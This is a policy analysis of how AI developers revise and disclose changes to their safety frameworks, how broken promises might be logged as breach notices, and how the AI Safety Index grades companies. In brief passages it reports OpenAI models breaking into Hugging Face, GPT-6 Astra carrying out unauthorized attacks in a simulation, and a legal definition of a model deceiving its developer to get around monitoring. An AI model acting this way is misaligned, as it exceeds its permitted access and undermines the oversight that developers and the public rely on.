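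Anthropic explained at length why it dropped the pause pledge. But it did not mention that it had also stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document. That document replaces the old version's promise of independent validation and tests by renowned outside experts with a shorter, more general passage about regular testing and independent review.

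When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it published a numbered list of twelve changes. Zhu found 42, of which OpenAI fully announced 18, partly announced 14 and left out 10. The share not fully announced (the strict rate) is therefore 57%, and the share left out entirely (the lenient rate) is 24%. OpenAI did disclose in the list that it may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. But it did not mention that it had weakened its commitment to give outside researchers and governments access for testing.

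Zhu traced 392 material changes this way across eight revisions that came with an account of the changes. The strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%. They differ because only the strict rate counts the third of all changes that companies described vaguely.

Longer accounts did not reliably tell readers more:

| Revision | Words in the account | Items listed | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
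|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 3 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 1,971 | 12 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 6 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 291 | 6 | 21 | 86% | 62% |

Google DeepMind identified a larger share of its changes in 358 words than Anthropic did in more than 14,000. Zhu concludes that the number of items matters more than the length, and contrasts OpenAI's twelve items with Microsoft's six. This comparison is weak because both companies listed one item for every 3.5 changes, yet their strict rates differ by 29 percentage points. Across all eight revisions, the strict rate has a correlation of −0.58 with the number of items, but only −0.13 with the number of items per change. The specificity of the items is a more plausible explanation. Microsoft's item about its "update cadence", for example, doesn't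 identify what changed.

### Whether companies are quieter about weaker promises

Zhu traced 306 changes to existing commitments, and 75% of them weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If those count as changes too, the share falls to about 48%. The 75% also includes 54 commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which Zhu coded as weakened. Without them, it would be 70%.

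On the strict reading, companies were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The rate was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions, though some of these contain only a few strengthenings. On the lenient reading, companies were silent about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. They were therefore about equally likely to leave out either kind of change altogether, but were more often vague about weakenings.

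This need not be deliberate. The people who write a change log may be keener on the new measures they have worked on than on the old ones they have dropped, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. Either way, readers who rely on these accounts will get too favourable an impression.

### How much weight the figures can bear

*Silent Revision* is a preprint by a single author, Zhu, and language models did much of the coding of the documents. A model from Anthropic's Claude family helped with the first pass, and Zhu then decided the disputed cases. Other runs of Claude repeated the coding as a check. No human coded the documents independently of Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test. Two of the eight accounts come from Anthropic's revisions, so Claude was helping to assess the company that made it.

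The models agreed well on which changes were material and on the direction of each change, but less well on whether a company had announced it. When two further Claude models checked a sample, agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

Most of the disagreement was about the line between "announced" and "partly announced", which affects the strict rate. But the lenient rate changed more when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. It fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%.

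The safest reading is that these accounts fail to identify around half or more of what changed, though the exact percentage depends on the counting method. Nobody has measured other industries in the same way, so it's unclear whether this is unusually bad. It's also unclear whether California's act has helped, because eight revisions are too few to show a trend. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the act took effect and 67% for the five after it.

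### An entry that anyone could read

Zhu proposes that lawmakers add a duty to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A standard entry would need five lines, filled in here for Microsoft's change to its review schedule:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old promise | We will discuss every six months how to improve this framework. |
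| New promise | We will discuss at least every twelve months how to improve this framework. |
| Direction | Weaker. Twelve months may now pass between discussions, instead of six. |
| Reason | To match our regulatory obligations. |
| Date | February 2026 |

This takes about fifteen seconds to read and requires no knowledge of AI. It also lets the reader question the reason for the change. If Microsoft was thinking of the Californian and European rules on yearly reviews, neither prevented it from continuing to hold a discussion every six months. Microsoft treated a legal minimum as a reason to do less than it had promised. The change is small and may be justified, but readers can't tell from the line Microsoft published about it that there is anything to question.

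Companies will be most tempted to write "clarified" or "updated" on the direction line. A simple rule would settle most cases. If the company can now do something that would have broken the old promise, the new promise is weaker. For example, going nine months without a discussion would have breached Microsoft's old framework but is now allowed. If a change makes a promise stricter in one way and looser in another, the company should write two entries.

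Few people will read all 86 entries, so the log could open with a tally. By Zhu's count, the tally for Anthropic's version 3.0 would be "56 promises weaker, removed or moved elsewhere; 4 stronger; 26 new", which a journalist could quote in a single sentence. But a tally counts a dropped pledge to pause the same as a change to a meeting schedule, so the company should list the most important changes directly below it, and critics can argue about the order.

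### How change logs go wrong

A redline can make material changes hard to spot by mixing them with editorial ones. When Anthropic moved its safety framework from version 3.0 to 3.1, its redline marked fifteen places in the text. Six were editorial, such as a new date, and the other nine made up five material changes. A patient reader could find all five, but for two of them Anthropic published nothing that showed whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. Zhu suggests that a redline would automatically satisfy the proposed duty, but a redline doesn't state whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment, which is half of what the duty requires.

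Redlines are also least useful for large revisions, when readers need them most. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, sets its August and November versions side by side. METR had rewritten the summary, renumbered the sections and added new ones, so the columns soon stop lining up and readers have to search for matching passages. Anthropic has redlined five of its eight revisions, but not the largest, which produced version 3.0. A company should publish both a list of changes and a redline, so that ordinary readers can see what matters and specialists can check that the list is complete.

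Some announcements summarize changes to a whole group of promises without listing each one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included a promise to delete a model's weights in certain circumstances if the company could not secure them well enough. Version 3.0 doesn't contain that promise. Anthropic wrote in its post that it now wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments", and Zhu counted the removal as announced because the post described the group the promise belonged to and the direction of change. A member of the public who read the post would not learn that the promise to delete weights had ever existed, so even the strict rate may be too generous for such readers.

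**Files replaced under the same version label.** Zhu found nine cases in which a company put a changed file online without giving it a new version number. Most of the edits were trivial, such as correcting the spelling of a contributor's surname, but Meta changed which models its framework covers. The original version 1.1 covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced it with another version 1.1, deleting words so that the framework covers only models that exceed them. Two people who had each downloaded "version 1.1" could therefore have read different commitments.

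Outsiders can catch edits to a safety framework by saving copies, as the Midas Project does with its Watchtower. A company can also make edits easy to spot by publishing a fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if even one character is altered. Anyone can recompute the code from their own copy and see whether it matches.

A change log is useful as evidence only if every old version stays online. Anthropic's compliance document has a change log covering four versions from December 2025 to July 2026, but when Zhu collected the files, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts them. In the March 2026 entry, Anthropic reports that it revised its risk tiers "across all four systemic risk categories". Without the earlier text, readers can't tell whether it raised or lowered them.

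A company that must log every change to its safety framework can keep the log short by making vague commitments. If the framework states only that the company "may consider" certain steps, later versions can hardly weaken it. A duty to list changes therefore encourages vague drafting unless something else, such as a minimum standard for the commitments themselves, discourages it.

### Telling learning from retreat

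Developers argue that they should revise their frameworks because they are still learning. The first framework is only three years old and was written for capabilities that no model yet had. Regulators accept the argument. The Code (Samwald and colleagues) has signatories recognize that their frameworks need "regular updates in response to improving and emerging model capabilities". It also requires them to keep their frameworks at least at the state of the art, so a company that never changed its framework would be breaking the European rules.

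Some changes that Zhu counts as weakenings may also be improvements. Anthropic's old policy required a full assessment when a model became notably more capable, which it defined as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. It also required one after six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Version 3.0 replaced this with risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic could argue that the new rule is easier to check, since outsiders can see whether a report is on time but can't observe effective compute. Critics could answer that a model's effective compute might increase fourfold between two reports. Readers can weigh these arguments only if they know the rule changed, and Anthropic gave the new schedule in its post without mentioning that it had dropped the fourfold trigger.

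Three extra lines in each entry would help readers tell the two apart:

- **What did we learn, and when?** A company that has learned something can usually point to it, for example a test that turned out not to measure the danger, or an incident that showed a safeguard was unnecessary. "Our thinking has evolved" doesn't answer the question.
- **What does the old promise's job now?** If a company drops a test because it was a poor one, readers should expect a better test in its place, or an explanation of why none is needed.
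- **Would the old promise have applied to any model we have built or plan to release in the next six months?** A company that loosens a rule long before the rule matters is more believable than one that does so just before a launch.

The third question is the hardest to answer vaguely. Anthropic has in effect partly answered it already, by saying in its post that it was restructuring its policy "before we reach these higher levels". A log would date that claim, so people could compare it with the models Anthropic later released. Companies may object that answering would reveal their product plans, but a yes or no reveals little. A false answer could be illegal in California, where the act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

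Changes over several years can also help show whether a company is learning or retreating. A company that is learning should sometimes find that a rule was too lax. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six, whereas Anthropic's version 3.0 strengthened four and weakened, removed or relocated 56. Anthropic therefore has more to explain, but these counts don't prove that it was retreating, because a company that promised too much at the start would also mostly weaken its commitments.

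California lets a developer publish a changed framework up to 30 days after making the change. A developer could instead publish the entry recording a change 30 days before it takes effect, so that customers, staff and critics can object while the old commitment is still in force.

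## Publishing a breach as a dated event

A change log records the promises a company rewrites, but not the ones it leaves in place and breaks. A breach notice records those. It treats a missed deadline or a broken rule the way people already treat accidents, as an event with a date, a case number, a reply from the company and a status that somebody keeps up to date.

A case number lets readers tell which alleged breaches a count includes. In September 2026 the Romanian business site Capital published *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, about the Midas Project's accusations that OpenAI had broken California's AI law at least three times that year. The article then discusses three models: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. Without case numbers, readers can't tell whether those are the three occasions or whether the count includes the earlier accusation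 about GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Filling in a notice for xAI's missed deadline

xAI's late framework looks like the simplest breach on record, but establishing the dates takes some work.

The file of xAI's first draft is dated 10 February 2025. In the draft, xAI (2025) wrote that it planned to release an updated version "within three months", which gives a deadline of 10 May. On 13 May, Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, a story on the technology site TechCrunch, that xAI had missed the deadline, and credited the Midas Project with noticing. Wiggers also mistakenly wrote that xAI had published the draft "in February at the AI Seoul Summit". The Seoul summit took place in May 2024, and the February 2025 summit was in France. The error doesn't affect the deadline, but someone writing a notice from press reports alone could easily repeat it.

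A second draft complicates the deadline. xAI (2025) dated it 20 February, made few changes and repeated the sentence about three months. Counted from that date, the deadline was 20 May, and TechCrunch's story ran a week before it. xAI could argue that the second draft was the promised update, though it still called the document its "first draft iteration" and promised another update. xAI still missed the later deadline by 92 days, since the finished framework is dated 20 August.

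The completed notice might look like this, with an invented case number:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case number | 2025-001 |
| Company | xAI |
| Kind of breach | Missed deadline |
| Promise | "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months" (draft of 10 February 2025) |
| Due | 10 May 2025, or 20 May if counted from the second draft |
| What happened | xAI published no finished framework by either date |
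| Evidence | Both drafts, the finished framework, and the report by Wiggers |
| Company's reply | xAI had not acknowledged the missed date by 13 May 2025 |
| What arrived | A framework dated 20 August 2025, with two firm limits but weaker wording on emergencies |
| Status | Closed: done late |
| Corrections | None |

The notice quotes xAI's exact words because they are softer than the press reports suggest. xAI "planned" to release an "updated" version, while Çelebi and others wrote of a deadline for a "finalized" one. It seems fair to hold a company to a plan it published with a time limit, but some readers will disagree, and they can use the quotation to judge for themselves.

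The record has a field for what arrived because "done late" alone would make the company look better than it should. The document xAI published in August was three months late, and it was firmer than the drafts in some places and weaker in others. The drafts had a table of tests for dangerous knowledge and skills, with each limit left as "X%" beside an example figure, such as a score below 15% on a test of practical virology. The August document set firm limits on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions and on lying. It still listed the virology test but gave no limit for it. In both drafts, xAI wrote that it "would" shut down a dangerous system in an emergency, but by August this had become "may".

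### Why incident databases leave out broken promises

Public databases already track AI incidents, so readers might ask why broken promises need a separate record. The AI Incident Database collects events in which an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses software to sort news articles into incidents, where harm has happened, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The monitor held about 18,000 entries by the end of September 2026.

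A missed deadline usually counts as neither an incident nor a hazard. When a man in Singapore faked a photograph of a crocodile in a reservoir, the monitor listed an incident because the authorities suspended water sports, which was a real disruption. The monitor listed a hazard when GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in a British simulation. xAI's late framework disrupted nothing, and a late document doesn't by itself endanger anyone.

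Some broken promises might still get in as hazards, because the software applies the category broadly. For example, it counted Anthropic's warning to investors, in its share-sale prospectus, that its AI could pose catastrophic risks as a hazard. But such an entry would be of little use here, because the monitor has fields for the type of harm, the industry and the people affected, and none for the promise, the due date or the company's reply.

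The monitor also relies on news reports, so it can't list a breach that no journalist has covered. TechCrunch covered xAI's missed deadline because a watchdog had spotted it. The method is poorly suited to accusing a named company of breaking its word, because a person has to take responsibility for an accusation, and here software writes both the entries and the reasons for each classification.

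### What the law makes companies report

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition, which appears in California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) and in an analysis by the California State Assembly, covers four events:

1. Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
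2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers added the condition of death or injury by amendment, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, so the earlier wording would have covered more cases. Developers must report within 15 days of discovery, or sooner if somebody is in imminent danger, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains.

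A company therefore doesn't have to report a broken promise unless the failure also leads to one of these four events, even though ignoring its own framework breaks the law and can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The duty to follow the framework is separate from the duty to report incidents, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, but that doesn't help a watchdog that has found a broken promise without an incident.

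OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and that didn't trigger the reporting duty either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion itself and later asked California to extend the law to models still in training. Its proposal covers conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise confidential information, but it would still not cover a missed deadline or a skipped safeguard.

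Other states may go further. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, as Gallagher notes, and The Next Web describes the New York and Illinois laws as stronger than California's. Neither account mentions a duty to report a broken promise, so even a stronger law may not close this gap. Whether the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require such reports depends on whether they define a reportable incident to include a company's failure to follow its own procedures, or only harm and the threat of it.

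One part of California's act does make breach notices more useful, because it bans developers from making misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks. A company that receives a draft notice can stay silent, admit the breach or claim that it complied. If it claims compliance, the attorney general can later test that public statement against the evidence. The act makes an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith, which gives some protection to a company that can point to unclear wording.

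### How Watchtower documents cases

Watchtower, a public dashboard run by the Midas Project, is the closest thing to a register of breaches. It tracks violations of developers' safety policies and changes to those policies, and links each case to a longer analysis. The dashboard grew out of similar work on the Seoul commitments, including a February 2025 report on whether the sixteen original signatories had kept their promises (The Midas Project, 2025).

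Gallagher's summaries of several of these cases contain most of the information a notice needs. The summary for Google's Deep Think gives the wording of the commitment, the release date, the scores that raised suspicion and Google's answers to two rounds of questions. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies' own publications, so readers can check it.

The summaries are also arguments. Gallagher puts the OpenAI and Google cases under the heading "Evading the rules", which presents both disputes as settled before readers reach the companies' replies. An advocacy group can argue its position, but a journalist or legislator's aide who wants to cite the case needs a neutral version. The Midas Project could publish a notice with a plain label, such as "promised safeguard missing (disputed)", and link the notice to its argument.

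### Who may declare a breach

The company knows most about what happened but also has the strongest reason to keep quiet. Still, companies sometimes have to announce their own failures. Under American securities law, for example, a listed company that can't file a financial report on time must submit a notice that it will be late. An AI developer could voluntarily give similar notice when it breaks a safety commitment, and its admission would end most arguments about whether a breach took place.

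A watchdog can speak freely but sees only what is public, so it can easily assume that a company hasn't done something it promised when the company just hasn't published it. The September accusations against OpenAI show the difficulty. Under a framework that OpenAI adopted in May 2026, each new model should receive a risk level from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. According to Capital, the Midas Project found no such levels in the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI disputes that it broke the law. It says that its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and that the new document explains how this approach fits legal requirements. OpenAI may never have assigned the levels, or it may have assigned them and kept them private. In its notice, a careful watchdog would state that OpenAI had published no levels and ask the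 company whether they exist.

An auditor with access to internal records could answer that question. Gallagher mentions AVERI, an institute that is starting to develop such audits, but warns that audits accomplish little if the rules lack substance. An auditor who tested Anthropic against its thin legal compliance document would probably find that the company had complied.

Regulators can demand documents and impose penalties, but they move slowly, often can't discuss their work, and may not get the documents they demand. In November 2026, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

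Anyone should be able to open a case, but there should be limits on what each party can call it. A watchdog could declare a breach when a company misses a deadline, because the date is easy to check. If the facts or the wording of the commitment are disputed, the watchdog should call the breach "alleged" until the company admits it or an auditor, regulator or court confirms it. Many cases will stay "alleged" for years because there is no independent body to decide them.

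### GPT-5.3-Codex and the ambiguous clause

The accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex would be hard to resolve under any system. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model, which OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity, without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account.

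In its defence, OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It added that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no long-range autonomy in its tests, a judgment its internal Safety Advisory Group had confirmed.

One of the two disagreements is about what the framework requires, which anyone can try to settle by reading the framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode read it and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". If he is right, OpenAI broke its commitment no matter how autonomous the model was.

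The other disagreement, over whether the model had long-range autonomy, matters only if OpenAI is right about the wording. In that case, the company kept its promise only if the model lacked that autonomy. OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure this and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. This suggests that the new model had long-range autonomy but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI never defined the threshold precisely.

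OpenAI's position is weakest on timing, because it explained its reading of the rule only in the safety report that accompanied the model, so nobody outside could object before the release. Johnston's group argues that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it first. A simple convention for notices would be to judge each release by the text in force the day before. The company could still argue that the old text supported its reading, but it couldn't use a new explanation as evidence.

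The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not comment on investigations, or confirm or deny that one existed. No public ruling on the case has followed. In September 2026 the attorney general announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion, and around the start of October he served a subpoena on OpenAI. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) adds that his department is monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly, but does not mention GPT-5.3-Codex.

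California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its unfair competition law and public nuisance law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint's introduction covers the intrusion and similar incidents and does not mention GPT-5.3-Codex. But the attorney general also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and that its assurances about safety were deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If a court accepts the state's argument, a broken promise could count as misleading the public, even where no law requires the company to report it.

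For now, a notice on GPT-5.3-Codex should carry the status "disputed, no ruling" and the date somebody last checked. Without that date, readers can't tell an unresolved case from an abandoned one.

### Deep Think and Gemini 3.1 Pro

The dispute over Google's Deep Think is about facts that only Google knows. Google had committed to running new evaluations whenever a model update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". After the update of 12 February 2026, Google first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had done further evaluations.

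Gallagher focuses on whether users had been using an unannounced model for the week before Gemini 3.1 Pro's release. That would be worth knowing, but the commitment applies to any material increase in performance, whether it comes from a new model or from letting an old one think for longer. The benchmark score rose from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro to 84.6% for Deep Think. This is an imperfect measure of the increase because it compares an ordinary model with a special reasoning mode, and the previous version of Deep Think would have been a fairer baseline. Still, with a rise of 53 percentage points, the burden is on Google to explain why the increase wasn't material.

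If Google did carry out further evaluations before the launch, as its second answer implies, it may have kept its promise. The commitment, as Gallagher describes it, is to evaluate, but she had asked whether Google had *published* anything new. The first answer suggests there were no further evaluations, because a company that had just run new tests would have had little reason to rely on the old ones. A notice should print both answers with their dates and ask Google what day the additional evaluations finished. If they finished before 12 February, the case is closed in Google's favour, apart from the complaint that it published nothing. If Google declines to answer, the case remains "alleged".

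### Replies and corrections

A company should see a notice of its alleged breach before publication. A watchdog might allow five working days for a reply and print up to 200 words of it unedited, directly below the allegation. If no reply comes, the notice should give the date of the request, so that readers can see whether the company had a fair chance to respond.

Fortune updated Nolan's story about GPT-5.3-Codex on the day it came out, moving OpenAI's denial higher and changing the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim. Fortune disclosed the changes at the end of the article, but people who had read the earlier version wouldn't have seen them. A form with a fixed place for the company's reply avoids this problem.

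Watchdogs make mistakes too. Gallagher describes xAI's framework as six months past a "self-imposed deadline", when it was a little over three months late. Her article also reports Grok 4.1's rate of lying as its rate of honesty. A group that criticizes companies for quietly rewriting documents shouldn't quietly rewrite its own. It should date each correction, leave the old wording visible and tell anyone it knows to have cited the notice. When it withdraws a notice, it should keep the case number in the register, marked "withdrawn". If a watchdog has issued 40 notices and withdrawn two, readers can then see that at least 5% of its accusations didn't hold up.

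A register of breaches also puts companies that make more checkable promises at a disadvantage. A developer that makes 40 checkable promises and breaks three will have three notices against it, while one that makes two vague promises will probably have none, even though the first may well be more responsible. Each company's page should therefore start with the number of promises it has made, so that readers see "3 broken out of 40" beside "0 broken out of 2".

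### What it can cost to be a watchdog

Groups that criticize AI developers may face legal demands. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and the Midas Project in 2025. A sheriff's officer delivered one to Encode's Nathan Calvin at home. According to Calvin, OpenAI wanted his communications about SB 53 with lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees, and information about Encode's funders. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said his group received a nearly identical demand for all its communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups.

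Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were part of the company's legal dispute with Elon Musk. He said Encode had sided with Musk early on, and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that delivery by a sheriff was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Calvin and Johnston both deny that Musk funds them. They believe OpenAI was trying to intimidate its critics, and Johnston suspected it wanted to bury his group in paperwork while two states decided whether to approve its restructuring.

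Kwon's explanation fits the questions about funding, since OpenAI was in court with Musk and secret support from a rival would have been relevant. It fits less well with the demands for communications with lawmakers and journalists. Johnston said that he would gladly have answered a simple question about Musk's money. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", though he agreed that Musk was "out to get us".

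The subpoenas came before the GPT-5.3-Codex accusation and didn't stop the Midas Project from making it. But a small group has to pay lawyers to respond to a subpoena, and a former employee may hesitate to talk to a watchdog whose messages could end up with OpenAI's lawyers. These are practical reasons to base breach notices on public documents wherever possible. A notice that rests on a dated promise and a dated release has no confidential source to expose, and another group can take over the case if the first one runs out of money.

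## Grading developers with letters

While a breach notice deals with one promise, a safety index sums up a whole company in a grade, so that people can compare developers without reading anything else. A prominent example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The institute published the fourth edition, Summer 2026, in July. The previous winter edition came out on 2 December 2025 (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), and no Winter 2026 edition appears to have followed yet.

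### How the institute arrives at a grade

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, which they sort into six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators)
- current harms (9)
- safety frameworks (4)
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities (4)
- governance and accountability (4)
- information sharing (10)

The evidence comes from company documents, outside tests, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies returned. On 3 June 2026 the staff stopped collecting evidence and sent it all to seven reviewers, mostly professors of computer science or AI governance. Each reviewer graded some or all of the domains, giving each company a letter in each one. The reviewers judged companies against an absolute standard, not against one another, and decided for themselves how much each indicator within a domain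 should count.

The institute then turned the letters into numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero, with steps of 0.3 or 0.4 for plus and minus. It averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

The domains count equally but contain different numbers of indicators, so an indicator's weight depends on its domain. If a reviewer weighs the indicators within each domain evenly, each one in governance is worth 1/24 of the total and each one in information sharing is worth 1/60. The indicator most directly about keeping promises, whether a company has honoured its Seoul commitments, is in information sharing. If every reviewer weighed indicators evenly, a company that went from an A to an F on that indicator would lose 0.07 points overall.

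The table sets the results beside those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score | Safety frameworks grade, winter to summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 | C+ to B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 | C+ to C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 | C+ to C |
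| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 | D+ to C- |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | −0.24 | D- to D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | −0.11 | F to D- |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 | D+ to D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 | F to F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | – | F |

### What the letters leave out

Judging by the published letters, the institute seems to round scores down. A C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, so Anthropic gets a C+ for 2.66, which is much closer to a B-. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, six of the nine companies would be one step higher.

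OpenAI would also have kept its C+. Its score fell by only 0.03, but that took it below 2.3. Google DeepMind lost more than twice as much and kept its letter. In the summer scorecard, OpenAI has the same downward arrow as xAI, which lost 17 times as much. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text.

A few small changes in grading could produce a drop of 0.03. If all seven reviewers graded all six domains, they would make 42 judgements about OpenAI, and changing four of those from a C+ to a C would lower the total by 0.03. With fewer judgements, fewer changes would be enough. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) lists eight reviewers, but by the summer two of them had left and one new reviewer had joined. The institute had also added two indicators, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents. OpenAI's lower letter is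 therefore weak evidence that the company became less safe.

A large failure can have equally little effect on the total. If the reviewers decided that Anthropic's safety framework was worthless, they would cut its grade in that domain from a B- to an F. A B- is worth at least 2.7 points and the domain makes up a sixth of the total, so Anthropic would lose about 0.45 points and end up near 2.21. Its overall grade would fall one step to a C, still above Google DeepMind's.

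### Whether dropping the pause pledge cost Anthropic anything

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, between the two editions. Its total score barely changed, and its grade for safety frameworks, the domain where the change should matter most, went up.

One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to the company is to reverse it. The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided similar pledges. Yet of these four companies, only Google DeepMind got a lower frameworks grade than before, while Anthropic and Meta got higher ones. Axios still put the finding about pledges in its headline, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

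One explanation is that reviewers grade a company's current framework, not how it has changed. They judged Anthropic's the most detailed and credited it for defined thresholds, a named responsible officer and outside review of its risk reports. Zhu found that Anthropic's revision mostly weakened, dropped or moved commitments, while Google DeepMind's April revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened. Anthropic's framework could still be better than its competitors' after these changes.

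It's also possible that the change lowered Anthropic's overall grade. The company finished 0.04 points short of a B-, equal to about a quarter of a point in one domain. If the reviewers would have graded its framework that much higher with the pledge still in it, Anthropic would have received a B- by keeping the pledge. But nobody outside the institute can tell, because it keeps individual grades confidential and publishes domain results only as letters. Someone who looked only at the grades would conclude that Anthropic's safety framework had improved, and wouldn't know that the company had dropped the pledge.

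### Other ways to score the same companies

SaferAI, the risk-management non-profit behind Stelling and colleagues' percentages, supplied the indicators that the institute uses for safety frameworks, but its own scores look far harsher. Its top score, for Anthropic, was about 35%, which would be a fail in most schools. At about the same time, the institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a C+ for the same domain. SaferAI marks each framework against 65 criteria, most of which no company fully meets, while the institute's reviewers use four broad indicators and their own judgement about what matters. Both put Anthropic first, so they disagree mainly about how much a company must do to earn a respectable mark.

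SaferAI also covers companies that the institute leaves out. The institute grades only five of the twelve developers that had published frameworks at the end of 2025. The other seven (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA) could break every promise in their frameworks without affecting the index.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a more structured use of letters, with seven criteria, including transparency and external scrutiny, and 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete. Graders give a framework a letter for each criterion, from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). They could do this through surveys, audits or a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, see the group's answers and revise their own. With separate grades, a company can't offset an F for transparency with an A for something else.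 But seven letters are harder to remember than one, and journalists would probably average them.

Other projects check whether companies did what they promised. The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker does this for each company that signed the agreement in Seoul. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) both failed to meet its plainest requirement, which was to publish a framework by the French summit. Whether a company met that deadline is a narrow question, but it has a clear answer that readers can check for themselves.

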